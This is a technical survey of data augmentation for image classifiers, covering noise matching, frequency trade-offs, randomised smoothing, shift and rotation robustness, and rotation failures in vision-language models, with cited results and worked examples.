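This analysis assumes small noise, except in the linear case. For $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=0$, where the correct answer is 0, the slope is zero, so the formula predicts no penalty. The true average loss is $3\sigma^4$, which is a negligible 0.0003 for $\sigma=0.1$, but 0.19 for $\sigma=0.5$ and 3 for $\sigma=1$.

Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) give a better guide to strong noise in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*. They describe the noise as blurring the target that the model learns. For example, if there is a single input, the correct answer jumps from 0 to 1 at some edge, and training examples lie evenly on both sides, then with noise of 0.5 the best answer at a point 0.5 beyond the edge is 0.84 rather than 1. This is because 16% of the noisy examples that land there started on the other side. Noise this strong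 breaks the assumption behind augmentation that the label stays true. Reed and colleagues also warn that training takes many more passes, since the model has to average out the noise.

Programs usually clip noisy pixels to the permitted range, so the noise no longer averages to zero for very dark or very bright pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 turns a black pixel into about 0.2 on average and a white one into about 0.8. Strong clipped noise therefore reduces contrast as well as adding grain.

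### Matching the noise of two sources

Suppose images from scanner A have noise of 5 brightness levels and images from scanner B have noise of 10. If a hospital uses a model trained on A with scanner B, the images will be noisier than those it was trained on. If the training set contains images from both scanners, the model can distinguish them by their noise, and it could use that difference as a shortcut if one scanner is used for sicker patients.

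The remedy is to bring A up to B's level. The variances of independent noises add, so the amount to add to A is

$$\sqrt{10^2-5^2}=\sqrt{75}\approx 8.66$$

Adding noise of 5, the plain difference, would bring A only to 7.07. Astronomers can use the same principle to match training images to the noise of a telescope survey. The method can't remove noise already in B's images, so if the model will be used on A, the options are to add noise to A's images at the time of use or accept a mismatch.

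It is tempting to skip the measuring and add strong noise to everything. If we add noise of 20 to both scanners' images, the totals are

$$\sqrt{5^2+20^2}\approx 20.6\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{10^2+20^2}\approx 22.4$$

The two noise levels differ by 8.5%, which is enough to identify the scanner from a single image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 50,176 separate samples of the noise, and the relative error in estimating a standard deviation from $n$ independent samples is about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, or 0.3% here. The difference between the levels is some 27 times that error. A real image also contains a patient, which makes the noise harder to measure, but a blank corner of 1,000 pixels would be enough, because the error there is 2.2%, about a quarter of the difference. Reducing the difference to 0.3% would take added noise of about 109 on a scale from 0 to 255, which would hide most of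 what the scan shows.

Drawing the noise strength at random for each image works better. If the added variance is drawn uniformly from 0 to 400, scanner A's images have total variances from 25 to 425, and scanner B's from 100 to 500. Only 19% of each scanner's images fall outside the range where these overlap, and within it the noise level can't be used to identify the scanner. Raising A's noise to B's level first, and then adding the random noise to both, makes the two ranges overlap completely.

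The noise must also have the right correlation between neighbouring pixels. Many scanners smooth their images, which gives neighbouring pixels similar noise. If B's noise of 10 has a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, the difference between two neighbouring pixels has a standard deviation of 10. If A does no smoothing, the noise in its topped-up images is independent, and the standard deviation of the difference is 14.1. The first layer of an image network can easily compute such differences, so the scanners stay distinguishable even though their noise levels are equal. It is safer to measure B's noise in blank regions or repeated scans and add noise with the same correlations.

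### How far noise training transfers

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found that training on one kind of noise gave hardly any protection against others. This matters because people often don't know in advance what noise a model will meet. They sorted ImageNet pictures into 16 everyday classes, such as dog and chair, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on one distortion at a time. Each network beat human observers on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than guessing on uniform noise, which adds to each pixel a random amount from a fixed range. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to a person.

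Training on more kinds of distortion didn't solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on eight distortions at once, leaving out either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. These networks classified 11 to 14% of images with the missing noise correctly, compared with about 6% for guessing and more than 70% for a network trained on that noise. The test was hard because they added the uniform noise to grey images whose contrast they had already cut to 30%.

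Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got a much better result from plain Gaussian noise. They took a trained ResNet-50 and continued training it with noise added to half the images in each batch. They tested its robustness on ImageNet-C, a standard set of test images degraded by 15 synthetic corruptions at five strengths each, in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. With the best noise strength, about 0.5, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Excluding the noise corruptions, which resemble the training noise, it rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

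Differences in training may explain why this transferred when earlier attempts had not. Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger distortions. Another group, which had seen only small gains from Gaussian noise, had trained from scratch with noise on every image. When Rusak and colleagues also trained from scratch, they got worse results than when they continued from an already trained model.

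They also found that a single strength of 0.5 beat a random choice among five strengths, by 47.1% to 45.2% on the corruptions other than noise. The five strengths went no higher than 0.38, so this comparison partly reflects weaker noise. The result doesn't contradict the advice to vary the noise when hiding a difference between scanners, because the noise serves a different purpose there.

AugMix, which blends chains of ordinary transforms, was better general-purpose training than noise alone, reaching 50.4% accuracy on the corruptions other than noise. Rusak and colleagues reached 50.6% by combining training pictures repainted in random artistic styles with noise from a second network, which learned to generate the noise that caused the most classification errors. When the generated noise could form small clumps, accuracy on snow improved, presumably because clumped noise looks a bit like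 snow.

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) tested how many training images need noise. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with anything from none to all of the images degraded, ten times for each setting. Degrading about 10% of the images gave most of the benefit on test images with the same degradation, so a model can learn to cope with a known noise from a small share of degraded images. The experiment doesn't show how the models would handle unfamiliar noise, because the test images had the same kind and strength of noise as the training images.

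In that study, Gaussian noise of 0.5 noticeably raised the loss on clean pictures as the noisy share grew, while in Rusak and colleagues' experiment the same strength did almost no harm. Image size probably explains much of the difference. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears. Shrinking a picture from 224 pixels across to CIFAR-10's 32 averages 49 pixels into one, which cuts noise of 0.5 to about 0.07. A strength copied from ImageNet is therefore far too high for tiny images.

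Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, added noise inside the network instead of to the image. They passed clean and modified versions of each training picture through a small network and measured how the differences in one layer's signals varied together. Then they froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest on clean pictures, adding random noise with the same pattern. On pictures with fairly strong motion blur, the network reached 64% accuracy when trained with noise patterned on motion blur, 29% with noise of equal overall strength but without the pattern, and 30% with no noise.

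The gain mostly disappeared when the pattern came from a different natural modification than the one tested, but patterns from one kind of deliberate attack did protect against other kinds. The main experiments used small grey pictures of clothing, though Preble and colleagues report similar results with a more modern network on CIFAR-10. These results and the earlier studies suggest that noise helps most when it changes the image, or the network's internal signals, in the same directions as the disturbance being tested.

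### Gains on fine grain, losses in fog

Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad, gradual changes of brightness, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Photographs have most of their strength in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all of them, so it obscures the fine detail first.

In the linear model, if a wave's strength varies across images with variance $v$, independently of the other waves, training with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ multiplies its best weight by $v/(v+\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a low-frequency wave with variance 1 keeps 99% of its weight, but a high-frequency wave with variance 0.01 keeps only half. The model therefore learns to rely on the broad pattern, which makes it vulnerable to anything that disturbs that pattern.

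Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found the same thing in deep networks. On CIFAR-10, training with noise of up to 0.1 on every image raised accuracy on shot noise, the grain in pictures taken in dim light, from 67.7% to 92.3%. But accuracy fell from 90.0% to 71.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 57.0% on low contrast, both of which mostly change the low frequencies. Despite these losses, average accuracy over all the corruptions rose from 77.3% to 82.9%.

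To check the explanation, Yin and colleagues added noise confined to chosen frequencies. The noise-trained network resisted high-frequency noise far better than an ordinary one, but it made more than twice as many errors when the noise contained only the very lowest frequencies. They also put a filter that removes fine detail in front of an ordinary network. Like noise training, this lowered accuracy in fog and low contrast but raised it on noise and blur.

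The size of the losses seems to depend on how much clean image the model still sees. The table compares Yin and colleagues' ImageNet results with those of Rusak and colleagues and with a newer experiment from *FastDINOv2*. In that experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model without labels on 100 ImageNet classes, adding noise to one random square of each picture, and then fitted a simple classifier on top. Each cell gives accuracy without and with noise training. The models and test images differ between rows, so only the changes in accuracy are comparable.

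| Where the noise goes | Clean pictures | Gaussian noise | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every image, whole picture | 76.2% → 74.3% | 44.9% → 69.6% | 57.2% → 47.4% | 44.5% → 35.8% |
| Half of the images, whole picture | 76.1% → 75.9% | 29% → 58% | 46% → 44% | 39% → 39% |
| One square of each image | 73.5% → 74.1% | 21.7% → 48.7% | 38.4% → 40.2% | 45.8% → 47.8% |

All three recipes gained more than 24 points on Gaussian noise, but only the first lost heavily in fog. The share of clean image is probably the cause, but this isn't proven because the recipes also differ in other ways. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding noise in squares lost between one and two points on snow and on two kinds of blur. An older method of the same type in Rusak and colleagues' comparison also gained in fog and lost on snow. Adding noise to half of the images, or to part of each one, is the sensible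 default for someone who needs protection against noise but doesn't know what else will happen to the images.

The trade-off persists in the CIFAR-10 results of *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), where one method raises accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 45.1% to 62.9%, but lowers it from 70.8% to 64.9% on foggy images and from 53.8% to 49.7% on low-contrast images.

Training on low-frequency noise did not protect a network against fog when Yin and colleagues tried it. They used noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, and accuracy in simulated fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% for the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% for the thickest. Their explanation is that a network can learn to ignore fine detail, because it can manage without it, but the low frequencies hold too much of the picture to ignore.

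AutoAugment, which applies a varied set of transforms, did better. With its brightness and contrast changes removed to keep the test fair, it reached 94.6% in fog, 95.3% on low contrast and 96.9% on clean pictures. It reached only 78.3% on shot noise, against 92.3% for noise training, so it doesn't replace matched noise where noise is the known problem.

In some tasks, networks already rely too much on low frequencies. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained on tasks where texture drives the classification learned low-frequency shortcuts, and that even the mildest fog cut their accuracy by as much as 70%. Removing low-frequency components from the images improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. Gaussian noise would probably make such a network rely even more on the shortcut.

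A later spectral study supports the frequency account but also shows its limits. In *Models Out Of Line* (2022), Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues trained three network designs on CIFAR-10 with no augmentation, with AugMix or with Gaussian noise. Accuracy was higher when the training images and the shifted test images had similar frequency profiles, but no single measurement of a model consistently explained its performance on shifted data. The overall size of the model's slopes, which Bishop's penalty reduces, was rarely a good predictor; a model can become less sensitive overall and still be sensitive to the particular way the test images differ.

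Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also examined CIFAR-10.1, a new test set that other researchers had collected by following the original CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as they could. It differed from CIFAR-10 mainly at low frequencies, where Gaussian noise helps least. If other changes in image source are similar, Gaussian noise will help least with those too.

### Randomised smoothing: noise with a guarantee

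The results above are averages over test images, so they do not guarantee anything about a particular image. Randomised smoothing provides guarantees for individual images by adding noise when the model makes a prediction as well as during training. Researchers developed it to counter adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes an attacker designs to make a model give the wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues proved the strongest possible guarantee for randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise.

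The method takes an ordinary classifier $f$ and builds a new one, $g$, whose answer is the class that $f$ most often gives to noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the program holds a vote:

1. It makes 100 noisy copies of the image, runs each through $f$, and takes the most frequent class as its candidate.
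2. It makes 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how many get the candidate class.
3. From that count, it works out a cautious lower limit $p_A$ on the candidate's true probability, set so that the limit is too high at most once in a thousand times.
4. If $p_A$ is above one half, it returns the class together with a radius. Otherwise it abstains.

The radius is the distance within which no change to the image can alter $g$'s answer. With $p_B$ as an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ as the inverse of the cumulative bell curve, it is

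$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The program uses $p_B=1-p_A$, so the radius becomes $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)=2.326$ and the radius is about 1.16. If the top class gets 99,000 of 100,000 votes, the radius is slightly smaller, about 1.14, because the lower limit on $p_A$ is then 0.989. With a top-class probability of 0.6, the radius is only 0.13.

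The proof bounds how far a change of length $d$ can lower the top class's probability. Of all the classifiers that give the top class a probability of $p_A$ around the original image, the worst has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. After the change, its probability for the top class is $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma\big)$. In the example, this is 0.91 for a change of length 0.5 and falls to one half at 1.16. Every other classifier does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for networks of any size or complexity. It can't be improved without knowing more about the network, because the worst classifier fails just beyond the radius.

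Noise augmentation makes the method useful. If a network is trained only on clean pictures, the noisy copies are unlike anything in its training data, and its votes would scatter. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained $f$ with Gaussian noise of the same strength as in the vote. On ImageNet, 49% of test images got a correct answer with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5, 37% with a radius of at least 1, and 12% with a radius of at least 3. Stronger noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image's detail, and ordinary accuracy fell from 67% with noise of 0.25 to 44% with noise of 1.

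The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. An answer without a radius needs far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, though the program abstained on 12% of the pictures. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$. Training a large network on noise from scratch adds more computation, and *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) avoids this by fine-tuning an existing model.

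A certified answer can still be wrong, since the guarantee is only that the answer stays the same. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the underlying network used alone. Most importantly, it covers only small total changes, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values. A radius of 1 allows one value to go from black to white, or 1,000 values to change by 8 levels each out of 255. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions that certify regions of other shapes.

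Everyday changes are much larger than this. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so brightening all of them by 1% of the full range is a change of size 3.9, well outside the radius of 1.16. Fog changes a picture far more, and resistance to tiny attacks does not necessarily carry over to it. In tests by Rusak and colleagues, a large network trained against such attacks classified 4.6% of foggy pictures correctly, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary network of the same depth. The guarantee does not cover movement either. Shifting a picture of a single vertical edge between black and white sideways by one pixel changes 672 values from one extreme to the other, which is a change of size 26, more than twenty times the certified radius.

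## Shifting and rotating: ranges, borders and built-in alternatives

Like randomised smoothing, ordinary training gives little protection against small shifts and rotations. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated test pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width, which left the objects easy for a person to recognise. They gave each network an average-case score, based on one random movement for each picture, and a worst-case score, based on 775 movements (every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts). The worst-case score counts a picture as correct only if the network classifies it correctly after every movement.

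| Test set | Training | Untouched pictures | One random movement | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random movements | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet | Random movements | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet | Worst of ten movements | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

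Augmentation with random movements from the tested range worked well on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy by five points in the average case but only 1.5 in the worst case, and it lowered accuracy on untouched pictures by ten points. A stricter version did much better. At each training step, it draws ten random movements for a picture and trains on the one with the highest loss, which makes training about six times slower.

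Average-case and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose two networks each misclassify 1% of all moved pictures. If the first network's errors all fall on the same 1% of the original pictures, its worst-case accuracy is 99%. If the second network's errors are scattered independently, it classifies a picture correctly under all 775 movements with probability $0.99^{775}$, or 0.04%. The average case is the right measure when a camera takes one picture at a random tilt. The worst case matters when somebody can choose the angle, or when a system sees thousands of frames and one wrong answer does damage.

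A worst-case score also depends on how thoroughly the tester searches. The standard ImageNet network's accuracy was 47.8% when the test tried ten random movements per picture and 31.4% when it tried the full grid. Following the slope of the loss, the usual way to find damaging pixel changes, missed most of the failures and gave 63.1%. The angles that cause errors are scattered, so a network may misclassify a picture rotated by 8 degrees but not by 12. Testing only the two ends of the range can therefore miss failures in between.

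Engstrom and colleagues also ruled out lost content as the explanation for the low accuracy. When they put each picture on a larger black canvas, so that no part of it could leave the frame, worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was still 15.4%.

### Why one pixel matters

Azulay and Weiss also explain why a one-pixel shift can change the answer of a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position. These networks save computation by repeatedly shrinking their internal maps, for example by keeping only every second value. The table shows a single bright spot in a row of seven values. A later layer adds up the remaining values, so the total should stay the same when the spot moves.

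| Step | Spot in fourth place | Total | Spot in third place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| Keep every second value | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
| Blur first, then keep every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| Then set values below 5 to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 6 |

Without blurring, the spot disappears or survives depending on where it falls, an effect called aliasing. By the sampling theorem, a signal keeps all its information only if the sampling rate is at least twice its highest frequency, and a sharp spot contains frequencies far above half the sampling rate. InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks Azulay and Weiss tested, shrinks its feature maps by a total factor of 60, so exact invariance holds only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels in each direction, or one shift in 3,600.

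Blurring before each shrinking step restores the match, but the next nonlinear step, such as a threshold, can create new sharp detail (last row of the table), so blurring is only a partial fix. In networks with blurring, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time when the pictures were smaller than the network's expected input size. Azulay and Weiss also trained a small network that never shrinks its maps. It was exactly invariant to shifts and about as accurate on CIFAR-10 as one that did shrink them, but the method takes too much computation for large pictures.

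Vision transformers cut an image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, so a one-pixel shift changes the content of every patch. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) modifies a transformer called XCiT to avoid this. The modified version shrinks the image in several small steps, and before each one it removes the frequencies that the coarser grid can't represent. It applies each nonlinear step on a temporarily finer grid, then filters the result. XCiT's attention, the operation that mixes information across the image, was already suited to this purpose because it relies on sums over all positions, which stay the same when the content moves.

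On ImageNet, the ordinary XCiT-Small was 82.0% accurate, but only 70.9% accurate in the worst case over all whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels. The alias-free version was 81.8% accurate, and 81.3% in the worst case. A method that needs less compute, which chooses its sampling grid according to the picture, also reached 81.3% in the worst case. With half-pixel shifts, however, it fell to 78.2%, while the alias-free version stayed at 81.1%. Training the alias-free version took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the ordinary model on the same eight graphics cards.

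Those shifts were cyclic: whatever leaves the frame on one side comes back on the other. When a real camera moves, new content enters instead, and the mathematical guarantee no longer holds. Michaeli and Soudry's network still beat the other transformers they tried on these realistic shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that a realistic one-pixel shift could fool networks designed for cyclic shifts 11% of the time. Such a shift also significantly changed the internal summary of about 40% of test images in OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two large general-purpose image models. Their remedy reduced the rate at which one-pixel shifts fooled such models to below 5%, but lowered accuracy by 1%.

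### Rotation in vision-language models

*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight models that answer questions about pictures could identify the orientation of photographs shown upright, upside down and on either side. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All eight recognised upright pictures, and most did fairly well on upside-down ones, but none could reliably tell the two sideways orientations apart. GPT-4o, for example, got 99% of upright pictures and 93% of upside-down ones right, but 69% and 19% for the two sideways positions. Human evaluators averaged more than 97% in every position on a subset of the pictures. Extra training raised a model's scores on upside-down pictures, but whenever it improved on one sideways position, it got worse on the other.

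Rotation also affects answers about what a picture shows. Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Relations Break*, turned pictures clockwise by 90 degrees and asked GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 how the objects in them were related. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each model lost between five and seven points. On MMRel, a set of yes-or-no questions, the losses were far larger:

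| Model | MMRel, upright | MMRel, turned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.8% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.0% | 30.5% |

Some of this fall may come from the answer key. If a cup is to the left of a plate, rotating the image a quarter turn clockwise puts the cup above the plate, but "left" is still marked as correct. Shin and colleagues defend the key by arguing that people mentally turn the picture upright before answering. But Claude's 30.5% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often answered based on the picture as shown.

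They also tested five open models on another benchmark, and four lost between one and six points. The fifth, DeepSeek-Janus 7B, scored exactly 64.66% in all three orientations, which may mean that it was hardly using the picture, since a model that ignores the picture would score the same in any orientation. Moderate salt-and-pepper noise also cut GPT-5.1's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about visible details from 74.1% to 64.8%. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so these scores describe the models of 2025 and earlier.

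### Which movements keep the label

The range of rotation angles should cover the tilts that pictures will have in use, but stop before any label becomes false. A 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, and at 90 degrees it is equally close to both. If the labels are directions, such as an arrow pointing left, right, up or down, each label holds for up to 45 degrees either way. If the arrows in the original pictures already tilt by up to 10 degrees, only 35 degrees remain for augmentation. A half turn or a left-right flip makes a label such as "car on the left" false, and a quarter turn moves the car to the top or bottom. The program can keep such pictures if it changes the label to match, but the model then learns equivariance instead of invariance.

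People have to work out such cases themselves. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine open vision-language models how short strings of characters would read after a half turn. The best model, MiniCPM-V-4.5, predicted 6.1% correctly, although it read 96.5% of the strings correctly when shown them already turned.

A rotation can also leave the label correct but remove information that helps identify the object, as with the upside-down dogs in PACS. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) found that networks are less invariant to rotation after training on ImageNet than before. This makes sense if knowing which way is up helps to identify objects in photographs. Tissue slides and galaxies have no natural "up", so their images can be rotated by any angle.

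Shifts rarely make a label false unless they push the object out of the frame or the label names a position. Bouchacourt and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with different parts of the standard random crop, which varies the crop's position and size. Accuracy was 63.5% with a fixed central crop, 69.1% with random shifts of up to 30%, and 70.1% with the full random crop, so most of the benefit came from shifting. A 30% shift both horizontally and vertically leaves about half the frame empty. Such large shifts probably work on ImageNet because its objects are large and central. A small lesion near the edge of a scan would need a much narrower range.

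The distribution of crop sizes within the range matters too. Bouchacourt and colleagues kept the smallest and largest crop sizes the same but drew small crops much more often, and accuracy fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Small crops make objects look larger in training than they will when the model is used. The settings for a transform should therefore include how often each strength occurs as well as the minimum and maximum.

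### Interpolation and borders

A quarter turn only moves pixels to new places on the grid, so it loses nothing. At most other angles, pixels land between grid points, and the program has to estimate the brightness there. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, which blurs fine detail. For example, if a row alternates between 0 and 8, a shift of half a pixel turns every value into 4.

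Interpolation also reduces noise. At a fraction $a$ of the way between two pixels, the weights are $1-a$ and $a$, and averaging multiplies the variance of independent noise by $(1-a)^2+a^2$. Over all positions between the two pixels, that factor averages 2/3. A rotation interpolates both horizontally and vertically, so it multiplies the variance by about 4/9 and the standard deviation by 2/3. Noise of 10 brightness levels drops to about 6.7, so rotating after adding noise would undo the matching of two scanners. The program should therefore add noise after rotating. In the earlier example of scanner A with noise of 5 and scanner B with noise of 10, rotation reduces A's noise to 3.3, and the amount to add rises from 8.7 to 9.4.

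Rotation also leaves part of the frame without source pixels. Turn a square picture by an angle $t$ inside a fixed frame with sides of length 1, and an empty right-angled triangle appears in each corner. If the triangle's longest side is $h$, the other two are $h\sin t$ and $h\cos t$. Each edge of the frame consists of a short side of one triangle, a stretch of length $h$ where the turned picture sticks out, and a short side of the next triangle. So $h(1+\sin t+\cos t)=1$, and the four triangles together cover

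$$4\cdot\tfrac12 h^2\sin t\cos t \;=\; 1-\frac{2}{1+\sin t+\cos t}$$

of the frame. At 30 degrees, this is 15.5%. The table also gives two ways of avoiding the gap for a frame of 224 pixels. One is to start from a larger original and rotate before cropping. The other is to crop the largest square that contains no empty pixels.

| Angle | Empty share of the frame | Original width needed to fill 224 pixels | Largest full square inside 224 pixels |
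|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 4.0% | 243 | 207 |
| 10° | 7.3% | 260 | 193 |
| 30° | 15.5% | 306 | 164 |
| 45° | 17.2% | 317 | 158 |

Most programs fill the empty corners of a rotated image with black by default, so a network can detect rotation from the corners. This becomes a shortcut if the program rotates one class more than another. Suppose a team has 900 scans of healthy patients and 100 of sick ones, and balances the classes by adding eight rotated copies of each sick scan. Now eight out of nine sick scans have black corners and no healthy scan does. A network can score well on the training data by using the corners, but this won't help it classify scans of new patients.

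Even when every class gets the same rotations, the type of fill matters. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks with either black fill or mirror fill, which reflects the picture at its edge, and found that accuracy dropped significantly when they tested a network on the other type. Networks trained with a randomly chosen fill for each picture roughly matched the better result on both types. But mirror fill can duplicate an object near the edge, which matters if the task is counting. Pictures in use usually have no fill, so real pixels from a larger original are the best choice where they exist. Masking every picture to a circle, in training and in use, also removes the corner cue, but discards 21.5% of the area.

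### Averaging over a group

Augmentation works best when the set of transforms is a group, meaning that combining two transforms, or undoing one, always gives another transform in the set. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, but rotations of up to 30 degrees do not, since two turns of 20 degrees make 40.

With a group $G$, anybody can make a model exactly invariant by averaging its outputs over all the transformed copies of a picture, which mathematicians call the picture's orbit:

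$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} f(gx)$$

Rotating the image by 90 degrees first only reorders the four terms, so the average stays the same for any model $f$, trained or not. During training, augmentation similarly averages the loss over random draws from the orbit.

*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) shows where the variance reduction that Chen and colleagues proved comes from, again for data in which turned pictures are as common as upright ones. It splits the variance of the loss $\ell$ into a part between orbits and a part within them:

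$$\operatorname{Var}(\ell)=\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid\text{orbit}]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\ell\mid\text{orbit})\big]$$

Averaging over the orbit removes the second part, the variance within orbits. Suppose two objects are equally common, and the model's losses in the four orientations are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on the first object and 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 on the second. The objects' average losses are 0.4 and 0.8, so the variance between orbits is 0.04. The variance within each orbit is 0.05, so the total is 0.09. Averaging leaves only 0.04, so 100 pictures give as precise an estimate of the loss as 225 would without it.

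If pictures in use are always upright, the first orientation in each list, the true average loss is 0.3, but averaging over the four orientations gives 0.6. The variance is 0.04 with or without averaging, so training on rotated pictures adds no precision and minimizes the wrong average loss.

Averaging can also happen at prediction time. Engstrom and colleagues ran their networks on several randomly moved copies of each picture, rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and combined the predictions by vote. Voting raised the standard ImageNet network's worst-case accuracy from 31.4% to 40.2% but lowered its accuracy on untouched pictures from 76.0% to 73.2%. Voting combined with training on the worst of ten movements gave a worst-case accuracy of 56%.

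Averaging over random angles is inefficient. *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models* (Klintebäck, Ortner and Silberman, 2026) compared random rotations with regularly chosen ones for fitting polynomial models of moving particles. A suitable fixed set of rotations made the fitted model exactly symmetric. With random rotations, the error in the symmetry shrank only with the square root of their number, so cutting it tenfold took a hundred times as many rotations. For example, if a model's output rises and falls once per full turn, like a cosine, averaging over eight evenly spaced angles cancels that wave exactly, while eight random angles typically leave about a quarter of it and 800 leave about a fortieth. Image networks are not simple polynomials and rotated images need interpolation, so the exact result doesn't carry over, but evenly spaced angles are still a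 sensible choice for voting.

### What augmentation leaves unlearned

Augmentation doesn't guarantee invariance. In *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, Nordenfors and Flinth (2025) studied when it still makes a network symmetric. They proved that, under some conditions on its design, a network that starts out exactly equivariant stays so if training averages over the whole group. But this state can be unstable, so a network that starts slightly off may drift further away. A large enough penalty on the non-equivariant part of the weights pulls the network back. In their tests with quarter turns of MNIST digits, networks trained with augmentation and a tiny penalty drifted, while a stronger penalty kept them close to exact symmetry.

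Augmentation makes the layers of ordinary networks more invariant, but only partly. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, developed scores for how invariant and equivariant each layer is, where 1 is perfect. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, with and without small rotations, shifts and changes of size. Augmentation raised the invariance of the deepest layer from about 0.28 to only about 0.41, even though the test used the same range of transforms as the training. It also raised equivariance in the deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62, so the network hadn't become more invariant simply by discarding information about position and angle.

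The invariance a network learns from augmentation also tends to hold mainly for images close to the training data. When Azulay and Weiss trained networks on CIFAR-10 with shrunken and shifted pictures, the networks became less sensitive to one-pixel shifts mainly at the picture sizes used in training. Bouchacourt and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, note that even in augmented models, invariance does not extend to objects held out of training. A network trained on rotated cats and dogs may therefore still misclassify a rotated bus.

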